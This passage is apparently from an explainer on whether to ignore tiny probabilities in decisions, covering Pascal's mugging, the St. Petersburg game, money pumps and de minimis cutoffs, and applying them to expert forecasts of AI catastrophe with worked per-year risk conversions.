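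Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with a cutoff of 1 in 100,000. If value has no upper limit, any sure payoff, however good, is then worse than a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of some greater finite payoff. A gamble at those odds is almost as objectionable as one at exactly 1 in 100,000. Raising the cutoff would exclude more such gambles, but it would also require people to ignore more real dangers. The cutoff would have to be 1 in 2 to give the woman at least an even chance of surviving the devil's offers.

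One possible reason to refuse the 9,206th trade is that even a slight fall in the probability of so large a prize is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer this with a sequence in which each step gives up very little. It starts with a raffle that offers a 1 in 10 chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change raises the number saved to 10,000 but introduces a 1% failure rate, and a failure still saves 999. The next change raises the main prize to 100,000 and lowers the number saved after a failure to 998. Each step makes the main prize ten times larger and, in the unlikely event of a failure, saves one fewer person. After 1,000 steps, a failure saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people.

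A discounter whose cutoff is 1 in 10,000 can accept all of this, because 9.9% is far above it. But if the chance of winning the raffle is only just over 1 in 10,000, a 1% failure rate takes the chance of the main prize below the cutoff at the first step. Naive and tail discounting both reject that step. They give up a chance of nearly 1 in 10,000 to save 9,000 more people because of a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of saving one fewer. This is harder to defend than refusing the devil, since the possible loss is much smaller and much less likely than the gain.

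Facts about distant places can also decide whether a possibility counts. Suppose there is a chance just below the cutoff that some number of happy people exist in another galaxy, whatever anyone does here. One option would add a minute chance of creating the same number of people here, just enough to raise the overall probability that this many happy people exist to the cutoff. Another would create a trillion times as many people here, with more than a trillion times the probability, but only if the distant people exist. Tail discounting does not rank the second option above the first, because the second leaves the overall probability below the cutoff. *In Defense of Timidity* replies that moving the cutoff slightly in either direction removes the anomaly. This is true of the example, but anyone applying the rule must still know about the other galaxy to see that the cutoff needs to move.

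Discounters can reply that fanaticism has problems too. A fanatic who values the St. Petersburg game above every finite payoff will regret playing it whatever happens, since every prize is finite and therefore worth less to them than another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some very plausible principles, fanaticism leads to this kind of result even without full expected utility theory. They also show that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. Tail discounting avoids both results, so the objections to cutoffs do not prove that fanaticism is correct.

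Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the usual alternatives to fanaticism achieve less than their supporters hope. Tail discounting ignores very small probabilities, but it can still give enormous weight to very small changes in middling ones, such as a rise from 50% to 50.0000001% in the chance of a vast benefit. Tarsney recommends an intermediate position that allows people to have no settled preference between a sure good and a long shot. There is then no need to find the exact point at which trading for longer odds becomes a mistake, but the theory may give no guidance in the hardest cases.

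### The money pump

Kosonen thinks that exposure to money pumps, which are sequences of offers that lead a person to a needless loss, may be one of the most challenging problems for every version of discounting. Discounters break independence, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Independence requires a person who prefers X to Y to also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y. Discounters break it because putting a gamble inside another gamble reduces its probabilities, which can push them below the cutoff.

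Suppose a woman ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and values every dollar equally. She prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 million, which is worth about $1,000 to her, to $100 for certain. Now suppose she must first win a 1 in 100 draw to receive either one.

- With the $100 prize, she has a 1 in 100 chance of $100, worth about $1 to her.
- With the million-dollar gamble, she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of $1 million. This is below her cutoff, so she counts it as nothing.

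Her preference has reversed, and a seller can exploit this. The seller gives her a free ticket that pays $100 if she wins the draw, and tells her that if she wins, she may exchange the $100 for the million-dollar gamble. She knows she would accept the exchange, because after winning she would prefer the gamble. The ticket therefore gives her a 1 in 100,000 chance of $1 million, which she values at nothing. The seller then offers to remove the exchange option for 50 cents. She pays, because this turns the ticket into a 1 in 100 chance of $100. She could have had the same chance for free by refusing the exchange after winning.

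One reply Kosonen considers is resolute choice. The woman decides before the draw that she will keep the $100 if she wins, and she sticks to this plan. She then has no reason to pay the 50 cents. But she must turn down a gamble that, judged at that moment, she prefers to the money. Another woman with the same cutoff, who had found $100 in the street, would accept the same offer. A defender of resolute choice must explain why a draw that is already over should lead the two women to choose differently.

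Another reply is myopic choice, which means making each decision without predicting later ones. A myopic chooser would keep the free ticket and pay nothing to cancel the exchange. But a different seller could start by giving her a ticket whose prize is the million-dollar gamble. She would pay 50 cents to replace that prize with $100 and, if she won, would pay again to swap the $100 back for the gamble. Whether she won or lost, she would be poorer than if she had kept the original ticket.

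The money pump works in theory at every cutoff, but it becomes harder to carry out as the cutoff falls. At Monton's cutoff, the seller would need a gamble that the victim prefers to $100 even though the odds of winning are near 1 in 2 quadrillion. The prize would have to be around $200 quadrillion, far more money than exists. A very low cutoff protects the person using it from most real sellers, but not from a mugger who offers days of life instead of money.

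### Dividing up a risk

Lundgren and Stefánsson reject all cutoffs, sharp or vague. They first observe that a probability that is negligible for a few people may not be negligible for many. A lifetime risk of death of 1 in 10,000 would probably kill nobody in a community of 100 people, but it would kill about 800,000 in a world of 8 billion. Peterson wrote that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible. In an imaginary population of 10²⁰ people, that risk would kill 100 million.

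A cutoff for personal risks must therefore depend on how many people bear them, and this creates a problem. Suppose a regulator ignores a one in a million risk of death when it falls on no more than 10,000 people, and a new chemical brings this risk to a country of 10 million. If the country is divided into 1,000 towns of 10,000 people, and each town assesses the chemical separately, every town can ignore it. But about ten people will die across the country, and the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000.

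To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess the whole population together. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that this would mean including everyone exposed in the long run, as well as the effects of other chemicals that may be introduced later. Nobody has the knowledge to do that. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), Stefánsson and Lundgren respond to Terje Aven and his co-author Seif, who defend the principle as meaningful and useful for handling risk in practice.

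The dilemma is less troubling for an event that would kill everyone at once, because no town faces it separately. But people can also divide a risk by its causes. In one of Smith's examples, the cutoff is 1 in 15,000 and a house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, made up of a 1 in 20,000 chance for each of two types. A buyer who considers each type separately can ignore both, even though the overall risk of asbestos is too high to ignore. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, similarly argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities damages a person's ability to decide rationally, because the result depends on how the person divides up those possibilities.

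Smith's solution is to base the cutoff on abnormality instead of probability. Smith defends it against Lundgren and Stefánsson in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as when a bus takes much longer than usual because it has broken down. Abnormality does not add up as probability does. Finding either type of asbestos is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two, so it makes no difference how the buyer divides the risk.

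Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that abnormal dangers can be serious and cheap to prevent. Addison's disease, a hormonal disorder, is abnormal and can kill if untreated, but cortisone treats it fairly cheaply. Extreme levels of radon are more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels, so a cutoff based on abnormality might exclude the worst cases first. Smith's proposal handles the asbestos example well but does not provide a safe cutoff.

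### How far the range can be narrowed

Most of these objections apply equally to a cutoff of 1 in 100 and a cutoff of 1 in 10⁵⁰, so they are reasons to doubt that there should be any cutoff, but do little to show which number is best. Someone who still wants a cutoff can only judge it by what it implies in particular cases.

The precautions people consider reasonable set a rough upper limit on the cutoff. Treating a probability as zero leaves no reason to spend anything on preventing the event, so anyone who thinks it sensible to search for planet-killing asteroids needs a cutoff below the chance of a collision. Lewis's figures put that chance between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. This makes the cutoffs of the Bernoullis, d'Alembert, Buffon and Condorcet too high, at least when applied to a century's risk. The limit is only rough because the chance of a collision depends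 on the period considered.

The lower limit on a cutoff comes from the choices it is supposed to prevent. In Bostrom's story, Pascal needs a cutoff above 10⁻¹⁶ to avoid giving the mugger his wallet. Monton's is about five times higher, which is just high enough. Schwitzgebel's 10⁻⁵⁰ is too low for this, but it would rule out more extreme gambles, such as Tarsney's example of trading a long and happy life for a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a better one. The 10⁻¹⁶ limit depends on the judgement that Pascal should keep his wallet, and on a probability that Bostrom invented for the story.

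Together, these judgements favour a cutoff between about 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁶. That range includes Tarsney's one in a billion, Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion and the whole band in *In Defense of Timidity*. Cutoffs within it still differ by a factor of up to 10 billion, and the arguments above give no reason to prefer one over the rest.

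## Is ignoring small probabilities ideally rational, or a shortcut for limited minds?

The right cutoff, if there is one, depends on why anyone should ignore small probabilities. Some philosophers think that even a perfect reasoner, who knew the chances exactly and could calculate without effort, should ignore the smallest ones, or at least may. Others think that people's evidence is too weak to distinguish a one-in-a-billion possibility from a one-in-ten-billion one, so their decisions should not depend on the difference. A more modest view is that ignoring small probabilities saves time and attention, and that someone with unlimited amounts of both would never do it.

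### Known chances and uncertain ones

Hayley Clatterbuck compares two casinos in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, part of a research organization's series for donors. In a well-regulated casino, a roulette wheel with 38 pockets lands on red with probability 18/38, or about 47%. This is an objective chance, a fact about the wheel that a player can know. In an unfamiliar casino with no regulator, a player might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair and that someone has rigged it to land on black every time. Her credence in red, meaning her degree of belief, is then:

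½ × 18/38 + ½ × 0 ≈ 24%

Her 24% combines the chance of red on a fair wheel with her doubts about which wheel she is facing. Neither of the wheels she has in mind lands on red 24% of the time, and a single red result would raise her estimate to 47%.

The probabilities in the St. Petersburg game are objective chances. Anyone who knows the coin is fair can calculate that the first heads has a 1/2¹⁰⁰ chance of coming on the hundredth flip. Pascal's probability that the mugger will keep his promise is a credence, since he has no records showing that one mugger in 10 quadrillion does so. He can only imagine a few stories in which the man is honest and many more in which he is not. Clatterbuck thinks most realistic long shots are like the mugging in this respect. She includes donations to avert an AI catastrophe, though she does not claim that their probability of success is tiny.

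### The one-life argument

Bradley Monton thinks people should ignore tiny probabilities even when they know the chances exactly. He argues that because a person lives only once, they have good reason to avoid an act that will probably make their life go badly, whatever its expected utility. Clatterbuck illustrates this with a choice between $990 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise loses $10. The gamble's expected value is one cent higher. Someone who could take it millions of times would come out ahead, but with only one try they will almost certainly lose $10.

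Barrington reports a starker case from Monton. A person with 1,000 days left to live can play a St. Petersburg game that stops after 999 flips and pays in days of life. The expected prize is 999 days, so staking 999 of the 1,000 days would be a fair bet by expected value. But the player would have a 7/8 chance of winning eight days or fewer, which would leave less than ten days to live. Pruss (2023) similarly argues that a person who maximizes expected value would accept a decade of torture in exchange for one turn at some finite version of the game. The absurdity therefore does not depend on infinity, and he takes this to support Monton.

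Repeating a gamble many times does not always make a win likely. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers humanity a coin flip every fifty years. Heads brings a vast number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone. The coin is so biased towards tails that 20 million flips, which would take a billion years, would almost certainly produce no heads. The prize is still large enough for Pascal to accept every time, though refusing every time would almost certainly turn out better over that period.

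These cases are a strong argument against always maximizing expected value, but a weaker one for a cutoff. At Monton's own cutoff, the 999-flip game is worth about 50 days. Someone with only 51 days left would therefore consider it fair to stake 50 of them, and would have the same 7/8 chance of ending up with fewer than ten. The cutoff limits how much a person will stake, but losing that amount could still be disastrous. General risk aversion addresses Monton's worry more directly, because it gives weight to the chance of a bad result, whatever that chance is. The argument also applies mainly to gambles with one's own life, since a donor who gives a small sum to a project that will probably fail has not made her own life go badly.

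As Kosonen notes, the philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that people may ignore very small probabilities, a weaker claim than Monton's view that they should. Smith argues that every rule for a practical activity allows some margin of error, and that choosing is a practical activity. He concludes that for any gamble, there is some probability small enough that a fully rational person need not consider outcomes less likely than that. The margin can differ between gambles, so his argument doesn't need a single cutoff for all of them.

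Clatterbuck objects that this comes close to assuming its conclusion. A builder who needs a board 10.5 cm wide may accept one that is 2 mm too wide or too narrow, but the builder can give a reason, perhaps that the screws hold equally well at any width in that range. Smith needs a comparable reason why leaving out a small probability makes a decision no worse. His view is also less useful than Monton's for criticizing fanatics, since it allows a rational person to keep counting tiny probabilities. Pruss (2017) agrees with Monton that rationality requires people to discount tiny chances of benefit heavily, but is unsure how small a chance must be for this to apply.

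### The pink vaccine

Barrington's objections are strongest against the view that people should ignore small probabilities they know. He writes about people with an absolute duty not to kill, but says that the same problems affect every theory with a cutoff.

In his main case, a clinician ignores any risk below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Adding a certain chemical turns the dose bright pink and makes it a hundred times deadlier, which raises the risk to 1 in a million. Both risks are below the cutoff, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose.

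The clinician could lower the cutoff to 1 in 50 million, so that only the pink dose's risk counts. But suppose a new blue vaccine arrives with a risk of 1 in a billion. To prefer it to the ordinary dose, the clinician must lower the cutoff again, so that the ordinary dose's risk counts too. Because killing is absolutely forbidden, giving no vaccine then becomes better than giving the ordinary dose, even though the ordinary dose was the best choice before the blue vaccine arrived and has not changed since.

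Someone who ignores an unlikely outcome also ignores how bad it would be. Suppose a surgeon must choose between two brain implants for severe depression. Each has a 49.9% chance of curing the patient, depending on her genes, and a 0.2% chance of malfunctioning and paralysing her. If the implant malfunctions, one type will still cure her depression and the other will not. A surgeon who ignores the chance of a malfunction will be indifferent between them. Similarly, someone who ignores the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work should be as willing to drive a car wired to set off every nuclear weapon on Earth if it hits a pedestrian as to drive an ordinary car.

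Ignoring a possibility for one purpose can spoil other decisions. Suppose you want to play the trumpet tonight but have promised not to when your housemate is home, which happens on one random night a year. If you ignore probabilities below 1 in 350, you ignore the 1 in 365 chance that he is home. A reliable billionaire then offers you $1 billion if he is home, in return for one cent if he is not. The bet is worth about $2.7 million on average, but you turn it down because you treat the chance of winning as zero.

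As with the playground paints, using ignored possibilities to break ties would help only if the better option cost no more. Nicholas Smith could say that the clinician may ignore the risks but does not have to, but that would still permit the clinician to inject the pink dose for no reason. In all these cases the person already has the relevant numbers and could use them without effort. The objections therefore have much less force against someone who rounds down because the numbers are unreliable or would take too long to work out.

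### Evidence that cannot separate small numbers

Clatterbuck defends rounding down only where the evidence is too coarse to fix a probability, and leaves open whether anyone should ignore known chances. A weather forecaster, for example, may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Where people cannot distinguish two probabilities, Clatterbuck says, they may treat them as the same, so 0.50001 can count as 0.5 and 0.00001 as zero.

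Monton calls such tiny credences amorphous. Suppose a mugger asks for your wallet, and you think there is a one in a billion chance that he will repay you $1 billion. There is also some chance that if you refuse, a second mugger will offer you $2 billion for it. If that chance is greater than one in 2 billion, you should keep the wallet. The right choice depends on how two tiny probabilities compare, and nobody has evidence that could settle this. Monton adds that people should prefer life-changing decisions that they would not reverse after a tiny adjustment to their probabilities.

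This partly answers the charge that every cutoff is arbitrary. The cutoff is the point at which a person's evidence no longer lets them tell probabilities apart, so it can be very low for a well-tested physical process and much higher for a stranger's promise. The rules of rational choice stay the same below the cutoff, but a person who wants to maximize expected value may be unable to tell which option does so. Clatterbuck admits that some arbitrariness remains. If you are 75% confident that the second mugger's probability is above one in 2 billion, it is unclear whether you are uncertain enough to round down.

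A harder question is why people should round to zero instead of to some other number in the range. Clatterbuck considers a missile whose chance of deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Ignoring that chance seems reckless. Her answer draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss, who allows people to act on any probability within the range their evidence supports. They can then choose among those probabilities for practical and ethical reasons. Wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the planet, so people should act on one of the higher figures.

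But if high stakes are a reason to choose the higher figure, the mugger can exploit this by raising the stakes. Clatterbuck's defence works only where comparable possibilities favour the opposite choice. For example, the missile might also have a 1 in 5 billion chance of falling into the hands of terrorists, who would use it to steer the asteroid towards Earth. When there are several such possibilities, people can't tell which way it is safer to err, and rounding them all down looks more reasonable. Her approach also risks being too permissive. If people always give some credence to a theory on which an event is impossible, zero is always within their range of probabilities, and they could round down whenever they liked. And it cannot solve the St. Petersburg paradox, where the player knows every probability exactly.

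Patrick Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* instead draws the line between events that are rare but fit our best understanding of the world, such as snow in Los Angeles, and events that would force us to abandon that understanding, such as magic. It compares two offers with the same expected value. In the first, a shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension in return for your pocket change. In the second, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if you hand over the change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek thinks most people would refuse the first offer and accept the second, although both will almost certainly help no one.

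Kaczmarek concludes that people may ignore an outcome if it could happen only on theories they scarcely believe, but not merely because it is improbable or would be astonishing. Suppose a device will destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is correct and do nothing if its rival is. If you think each theory equally likely, it would be wrong to switch the device on, even though physicists may one day find the rejected theory absurd. Kaczmarek's view explains the difference between the two offers better than a cutoff on probability does, but it also needs a cutoff for how little credence a theory must have before people may ignore it.

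### Ignoring what we know to be false

Another way to avoid picking a number is to ignore possibilities that one knows are false. Frank Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) combines the idea that knowledge should guide action with the idea that people know many nontrivial things. A player who knows that the coin will not land tails fifty times in a row can ignore that possibility and maximize expected value over the rest. Pascal can do the same if he knows that the mugger is lying.

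Kosonen doubts that this avoids the need for a cutoff. Many philosophers think that people cannot know that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. If they are right, a player cannot know that a long run of tails will not happen, and the St. Petersburg paradox remains. If people can know such things, there must be a cutoff, perhaps a vague one, for how high a probability has to be for knowledge.

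Tomi Francis and Kosonen also argue that people who discount in this way are open to a money pump, because they can lose knowledge when they get new evidence. Suppose a woman holds a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize for guessing at least five of seven numbers. She knows that another ticket, which pays a huge prize for guessing all seven, will lose. If she gets five numbers right, she will no longer know this, and would accept an offer to swap her ticket for the other one. Today she would pay to cancel that offer. Hong could avoid this problem if anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, but philosophers dispute that principle.

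The approach may also fail when the stakes are high. A woman may know where she parked her car and still be unwilling to bet her life on it. Some philosophers conclude that what a person knows depends partly on what is at stake. If so, people may be able to know that a possibility is false when they are choosing a picnic spot, but not when they are trying to protect a city.

### Saving time and thought

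On the most modest view, people ignore small probabilities because considering everything would take too long. Martin Smith describes and rejects this view in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, and names Matthew Adler as a supporter. Adler holds that ignoring small risks benefits only people with limited powers of reasoning, and that an ideal reasoner would not do it.

This view gives a simple rule for choosing a cutoff, which is to think about a possibility only if the expected benefit of doing so is greater than the value of the time it takes. Suppose a minute of your time is worth 50 cents, and a minute's thought would let you avoid a possible loss of $10,000. The minute is worth spending only if the probability of the loss is above 1 in 20,000. For a possible loss of $10 billion, the cutoff falls to 1 in 20 billion. The cutoff is not arbitrary, because it depends on the value of your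 time and the size of the stakes. It also explains why people treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of rain differently from a 1 in 10,000 chance of a reactor meltdown. Nobody can calculate the cutoff for every possibility, because the calculation takes time too, so people need a rough habit of ignoring small probabilities and some sense of when to suspend it.

Neugebauer's experiments are consistent with this. He asked people how much they would pay to play St. Petersburg games that stop after a set number of flips, which caps the prize. In the first of three studies, people offered the same amounts for games of different lengths. He used the other two to look for the point at which length began to matter. He found the same spread of offers for every game with a top prize above 16 euros and probabilities below 1/16. He also reports that offers were the same for all versions that allowed more than six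 tails in a row, and concludes that people neglect outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less.

Neugebauer's explanation is that people care about more than 16 euros but ignore the less likely prizes. They may instead have thought the extra flips made too little difference to be worth working out. The prizes double as their probabilities halve, so each extra flip adds at most about a euro to the expected prize, and is worth less than that to someone averse to risk. Neugebauer calls the behaviour boundedly rational, meaning reasonable for people with limited time and ability.

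The experiments are evidence about how people price small gambles, but they do not establish that 1/64 is a sensible cutoff. Hardly anyone would dismiss a 1 in 64 chance of death as too small to consider. Common behaviour can also be mistaken, and Neugebauer suggests that neglecting small probabilities may have made great disasters more likely.

The shortcut view's main weakness is that it does not explain why Pascal should keep his wallet. The mugger has already described the stakes, and the calculation takes only a moment. An ideal reasoner who values happy days without limit would do the calculation and pay. Martin Smith makes this point with a version in which a stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless you give him your wallet. Smith thinks you may keep it however bad the war would be, and that having more time to think would not change this. He concludes that ignoring small risks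 may belong in a theory of ideal rationality.

Besides the asbestos case, he has another reason for basing the cutoff on abnormality instead of probability. You might drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, despite a slight chance of killing someone on the way. But you would not get the same painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery where one ticket means death, even if the lottery had so many tickets that it was safer than the drive. A fatal crash needs a special explanation, such as failed brakes, but drawing the fatal ticket instead of another does not.

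Smith leaves one problem with this test open. Suppose twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any of them fails. Each failure would be abnormal, so on his account a collapse would be abnormal too, and people might be free to ignore it. But if each support has an independent 2% chance of failing, the roof has about a one in three chance of collapsing.

### When a probability is uncertain but not tiny

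Suppose, for illustration, that someone who has studied the arguments about AI can only narrow the probability that it will cause human extinction this century to between 0.1% and 20%. The bottom of that range is a thousand times higher than one in a million, so neither Monton's argument nor Nicholas Smith's gives her a reason to ignore the danger itself. Only the largest cutoffs, such as those that Nicolaus Bernoulli and d'Alembert used to price games, would exclude part of the range.

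Coarse evidence does not justify ignoring the risk either. She may be unable to tell 3% from 5%, and could reasonably treat them as the same, but neither is close to zero. The same applies if she doubts the whole case for AI risk. Suppose she is 90% confident that the case is mistaken and that AI could not cause extinction, but thinks the probability of extinction is 10% if the case is correct. Her overall probability is then 1%. Rounding this down to zero because her favourite theory implies zero would be like treating red as impossible in the unregulated casino because the wheel is probably rigged. Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, argues that even a 1% credence in a theory with extreme stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever the more credible theories imply.

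Kaczmarek's test gives the same result for her, since she has 10% credence in the theory and so does more than scarcely believe it. Someone who gave that theory a one in a billion chance could ignore the danger. Under Hong's approach, people could also ignore the danger if they knew that AI would not cause extinction, but someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that it will can hardly claim to know that it won't.

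Martin Smith's theory is harder to apply, because it might allow people to ignore even a 10% risk if the outcome were abnormal enough. People who expect AI systems to behave much like earlier software would probably think that extinction needs a special explanation. Others think that losing control is the normal result of building systems more capable than their makers, and that a safe outcome would need explaining. The case resembles the damaged roof. If the probability of extinction were 10%, most people would want to take the risk into account, however abnormal the outcome.

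The coarseness of the evidence matters more when deciding what to do about the danger. An AI safety programme may have only a small effect on the probability of catastrophe, and might increase it, for instance by speeding up development. Rethink Priorities warns against counting the chance that a new technology averts an AI catastrophe while ignoring the chance that it hastens one. Someone can be confident that the probability of catastrophe is well above any plausible cutoff but lack the evidence to tell whether a particular project would reduce it.

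If ignoring small probabilities is a shortcut for limited minds, whether it is justified depends on what thinking about the risk could achieve. A one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, and a 1% chance amounts to 80 million. Anyone with a realistic prospect of reducing even the smaller risk has good reason to spend more than a moment on it. Governments and large funders have no excuse for ignoring either risk out of habit, because they can afford the analysis and might be able to act on it. An ordinary person who can't affect the outcome may still do better to think about something else, even if the probability is high.

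## How can an estimate and a cutoff be put in the same units?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 10% probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if the technology advances rapidly. That is a thousand times Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, but the forecast covers about 74 years, while Buffon's figure was a man's risk of dying within a day. Averaged per day, the forecast is below the cutoff. Comparing an estimate with a cutoff therefore requires knowing what period each covers, which event the forecaster was asked about, what the forecast assumes and whose probability it is.

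### What the number describes

People who work on AI risk often quote a "P(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and there is no standard way to calculate P(doom). Someone who thinks disempowerment is fairly likely but extinction is very unlikely could honestly give a high number or a low one, depending on which outcome they mean by "doom".

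Estimates of AI catastrophe depend on how catastrophe is defined, as two surveys from mid-2026 show. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026) reports on an MIT study of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic by late 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that the study counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress, but that survey's definition required the deaths of over 800 million people within five years, so both figures could be right.

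Similar definitions can produce very different answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two median forecasts from 2023, in which experts expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and "full automation of labor" by 2116. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the probability and the average loss in an expected-value calculation must also belong to the same event. If the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is 10%, and one in twenty such catastrophes would lead to extinction, the probability of extinction by this route is 0.5%. Multiplying the full 10% by the loss of all future generations would overstate the expected loss from extinction twentyfold.

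Conditions need similar care. The 10% forecast assumes that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. If AI remains merely a capable assistant, the median falls to 2%. A person who gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75%, and accepts both medians, should compare this total with her cutoff:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

The MIT figures are also conditional, because they assume business as usual. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives a separate set of probabilities for a world that adopts "pragmatic mitigations". Someone deciding whether to support those mitigations needs both sets, because the difference between them is the mitigations' estimated effect.

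A decision-maker has to apply a cutoff to her own probability. A group's median estimate is evidence about what that probability should be, but it can hide a deep split. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists individual estimates that run from below 0.01% to between 10% and 25%, and describes two opposed camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. If six of eleven experts say 0.005% and the other five say 20%, the median is 0.005%, which is below a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, while the average is about 9%. If one of the six changed sides, the median would jump to 20%. A decision-maker who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right should use about 10%, whichever camp is larger.

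Her probability is also a different kind from Buffon's. He took a frequency from mortality tables, but she has to use a credence because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. The two are still comparable, since Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, allows a cutoff to apply to either kind. Lundgren and Stefánsson also point out that even people who mean their cutoff for objective chances will often have to apply it to their own estimates of those chances.

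### From a day to a century

If an event has probability p in one period, the chance of getting through that period safely is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n such periods is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the risk stays the same and each period is independent of the others. The probability that the event happens at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For example, *What Are Flood Maps?*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, defines a high-risk area as one with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any given year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the formula gives 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, which agrees with the 1 in 4 chance that FEMA quotes to homeowners in *What's Your Flood Risk?*. Multiplying 1% by 30 gives 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts a house that floods twice as two flooded houses.

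Conversely, if the total probability over n periods is P, the probability in each period is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The table uses both formulas to compare the 10% forecast with the two cutoffs that came from daily risks of death, with 2026 to 2100 counted as 74 years.

| | One day | One year | 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon's 1 in 10,000 | 100 in a million | 3.6% | 93% |
| Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 | 7 in a million | 0.25% | 17% |
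| AI forecast of 10% by 2100 | 4 in a million | 0.14% | 10% |

The forecast is below both cutoffs in every column. It is above Buffon's 1 in 10,000 only if that figure is left unconverted and compared with the forecast for the full 74 years.

In the translation by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, Buffon applied his figure of 1 in 10,000 to all games, bets, perils and risks, with no period attached. Reading it as a daily limit would make the forecast negligible, but it would also make a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2100 negligible, because spread evenly that chance comes to less than 1 in 10,000 a day.

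One of Buffon's own examples shows what can go wrong when a small chance recurs. A man buys a ticket in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks. Buffon says his hope of winning is zero. If the man insists on buying a ticket every day, Buffon suggests betting him at even odds that he will die before he wins. Buffon meant this to cure the man of hope, but if the bet is roughly fair, the man has close to an even chance of winning in his lifetime, even though each ticket's chance is negligible by Buffon's standard.

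The choice of period matters less for smaller cutoffs. Even over a single day, a 10% forecast comes to 4 in a million, which is above a cutoff of one in a million and far above one in a billion.

### When the risk changes from year to year

The conversion assumes a constant risk, but few people expect the danger from AI to stay the same. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about earlier dates. With rapid progress, the median estimates were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With slow progress, they were 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

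These figures imply a different yearly risk for each period of the century. In the rapid scenario, humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe until 2050 and a 90% chance of avoiding it until 2100. If humanity avoids it until 2050, the chance of avoiding it for the next fifty years is 90/95, or 94.7%. The risk over those fifty years is therefore 5.3%, or about 1.1 in 1,000 a year.

| Period | Yearly risk with slow progress | Yearly risk with rapid progress |
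|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 0.2 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 2.1 in 1,000 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.2 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| Average | 0.3 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |

The risk is highest at the start if progress is rapid, and between 2030 and 2050 if it is slow. The rates come from medians for separate dates, so perhaps no single expert would accept all of them. They still suggest that, if progress is rapid, an average over the century understates the risk in the next few years by almost half.

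The danger could be far more concentrated than this. If all of the 10% fell within five years, while people were learning to control the first systems more capable than themselves, the risk during that time would be about 2.1% a year, fifteen times the average. The daily risk would still be about 1 in 17,000, below Buffon's 1 in 10,000. It would exceed his figure only if all the danger fell within about three years. Whether a forecast passes a daily cutoff can therefore depend on a guess about timing, which a single figure for 2100 does not include.

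The years may also not be independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, and that if it is, there is a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2100. She thinks there is no such danger otherwise, so her total is 10%. Extending this to 740 years with the formula would give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But her probability can't exceed 20%, because in the other 80% of cases the catastrophe never happens. Each decade without a catastrophe would also be evidence that AI is controllable, and should lower her estimate for the next one. The formula is therefore more reliable for turning a forecast into a yearly average than for extending it past its end date.

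### Which period to use

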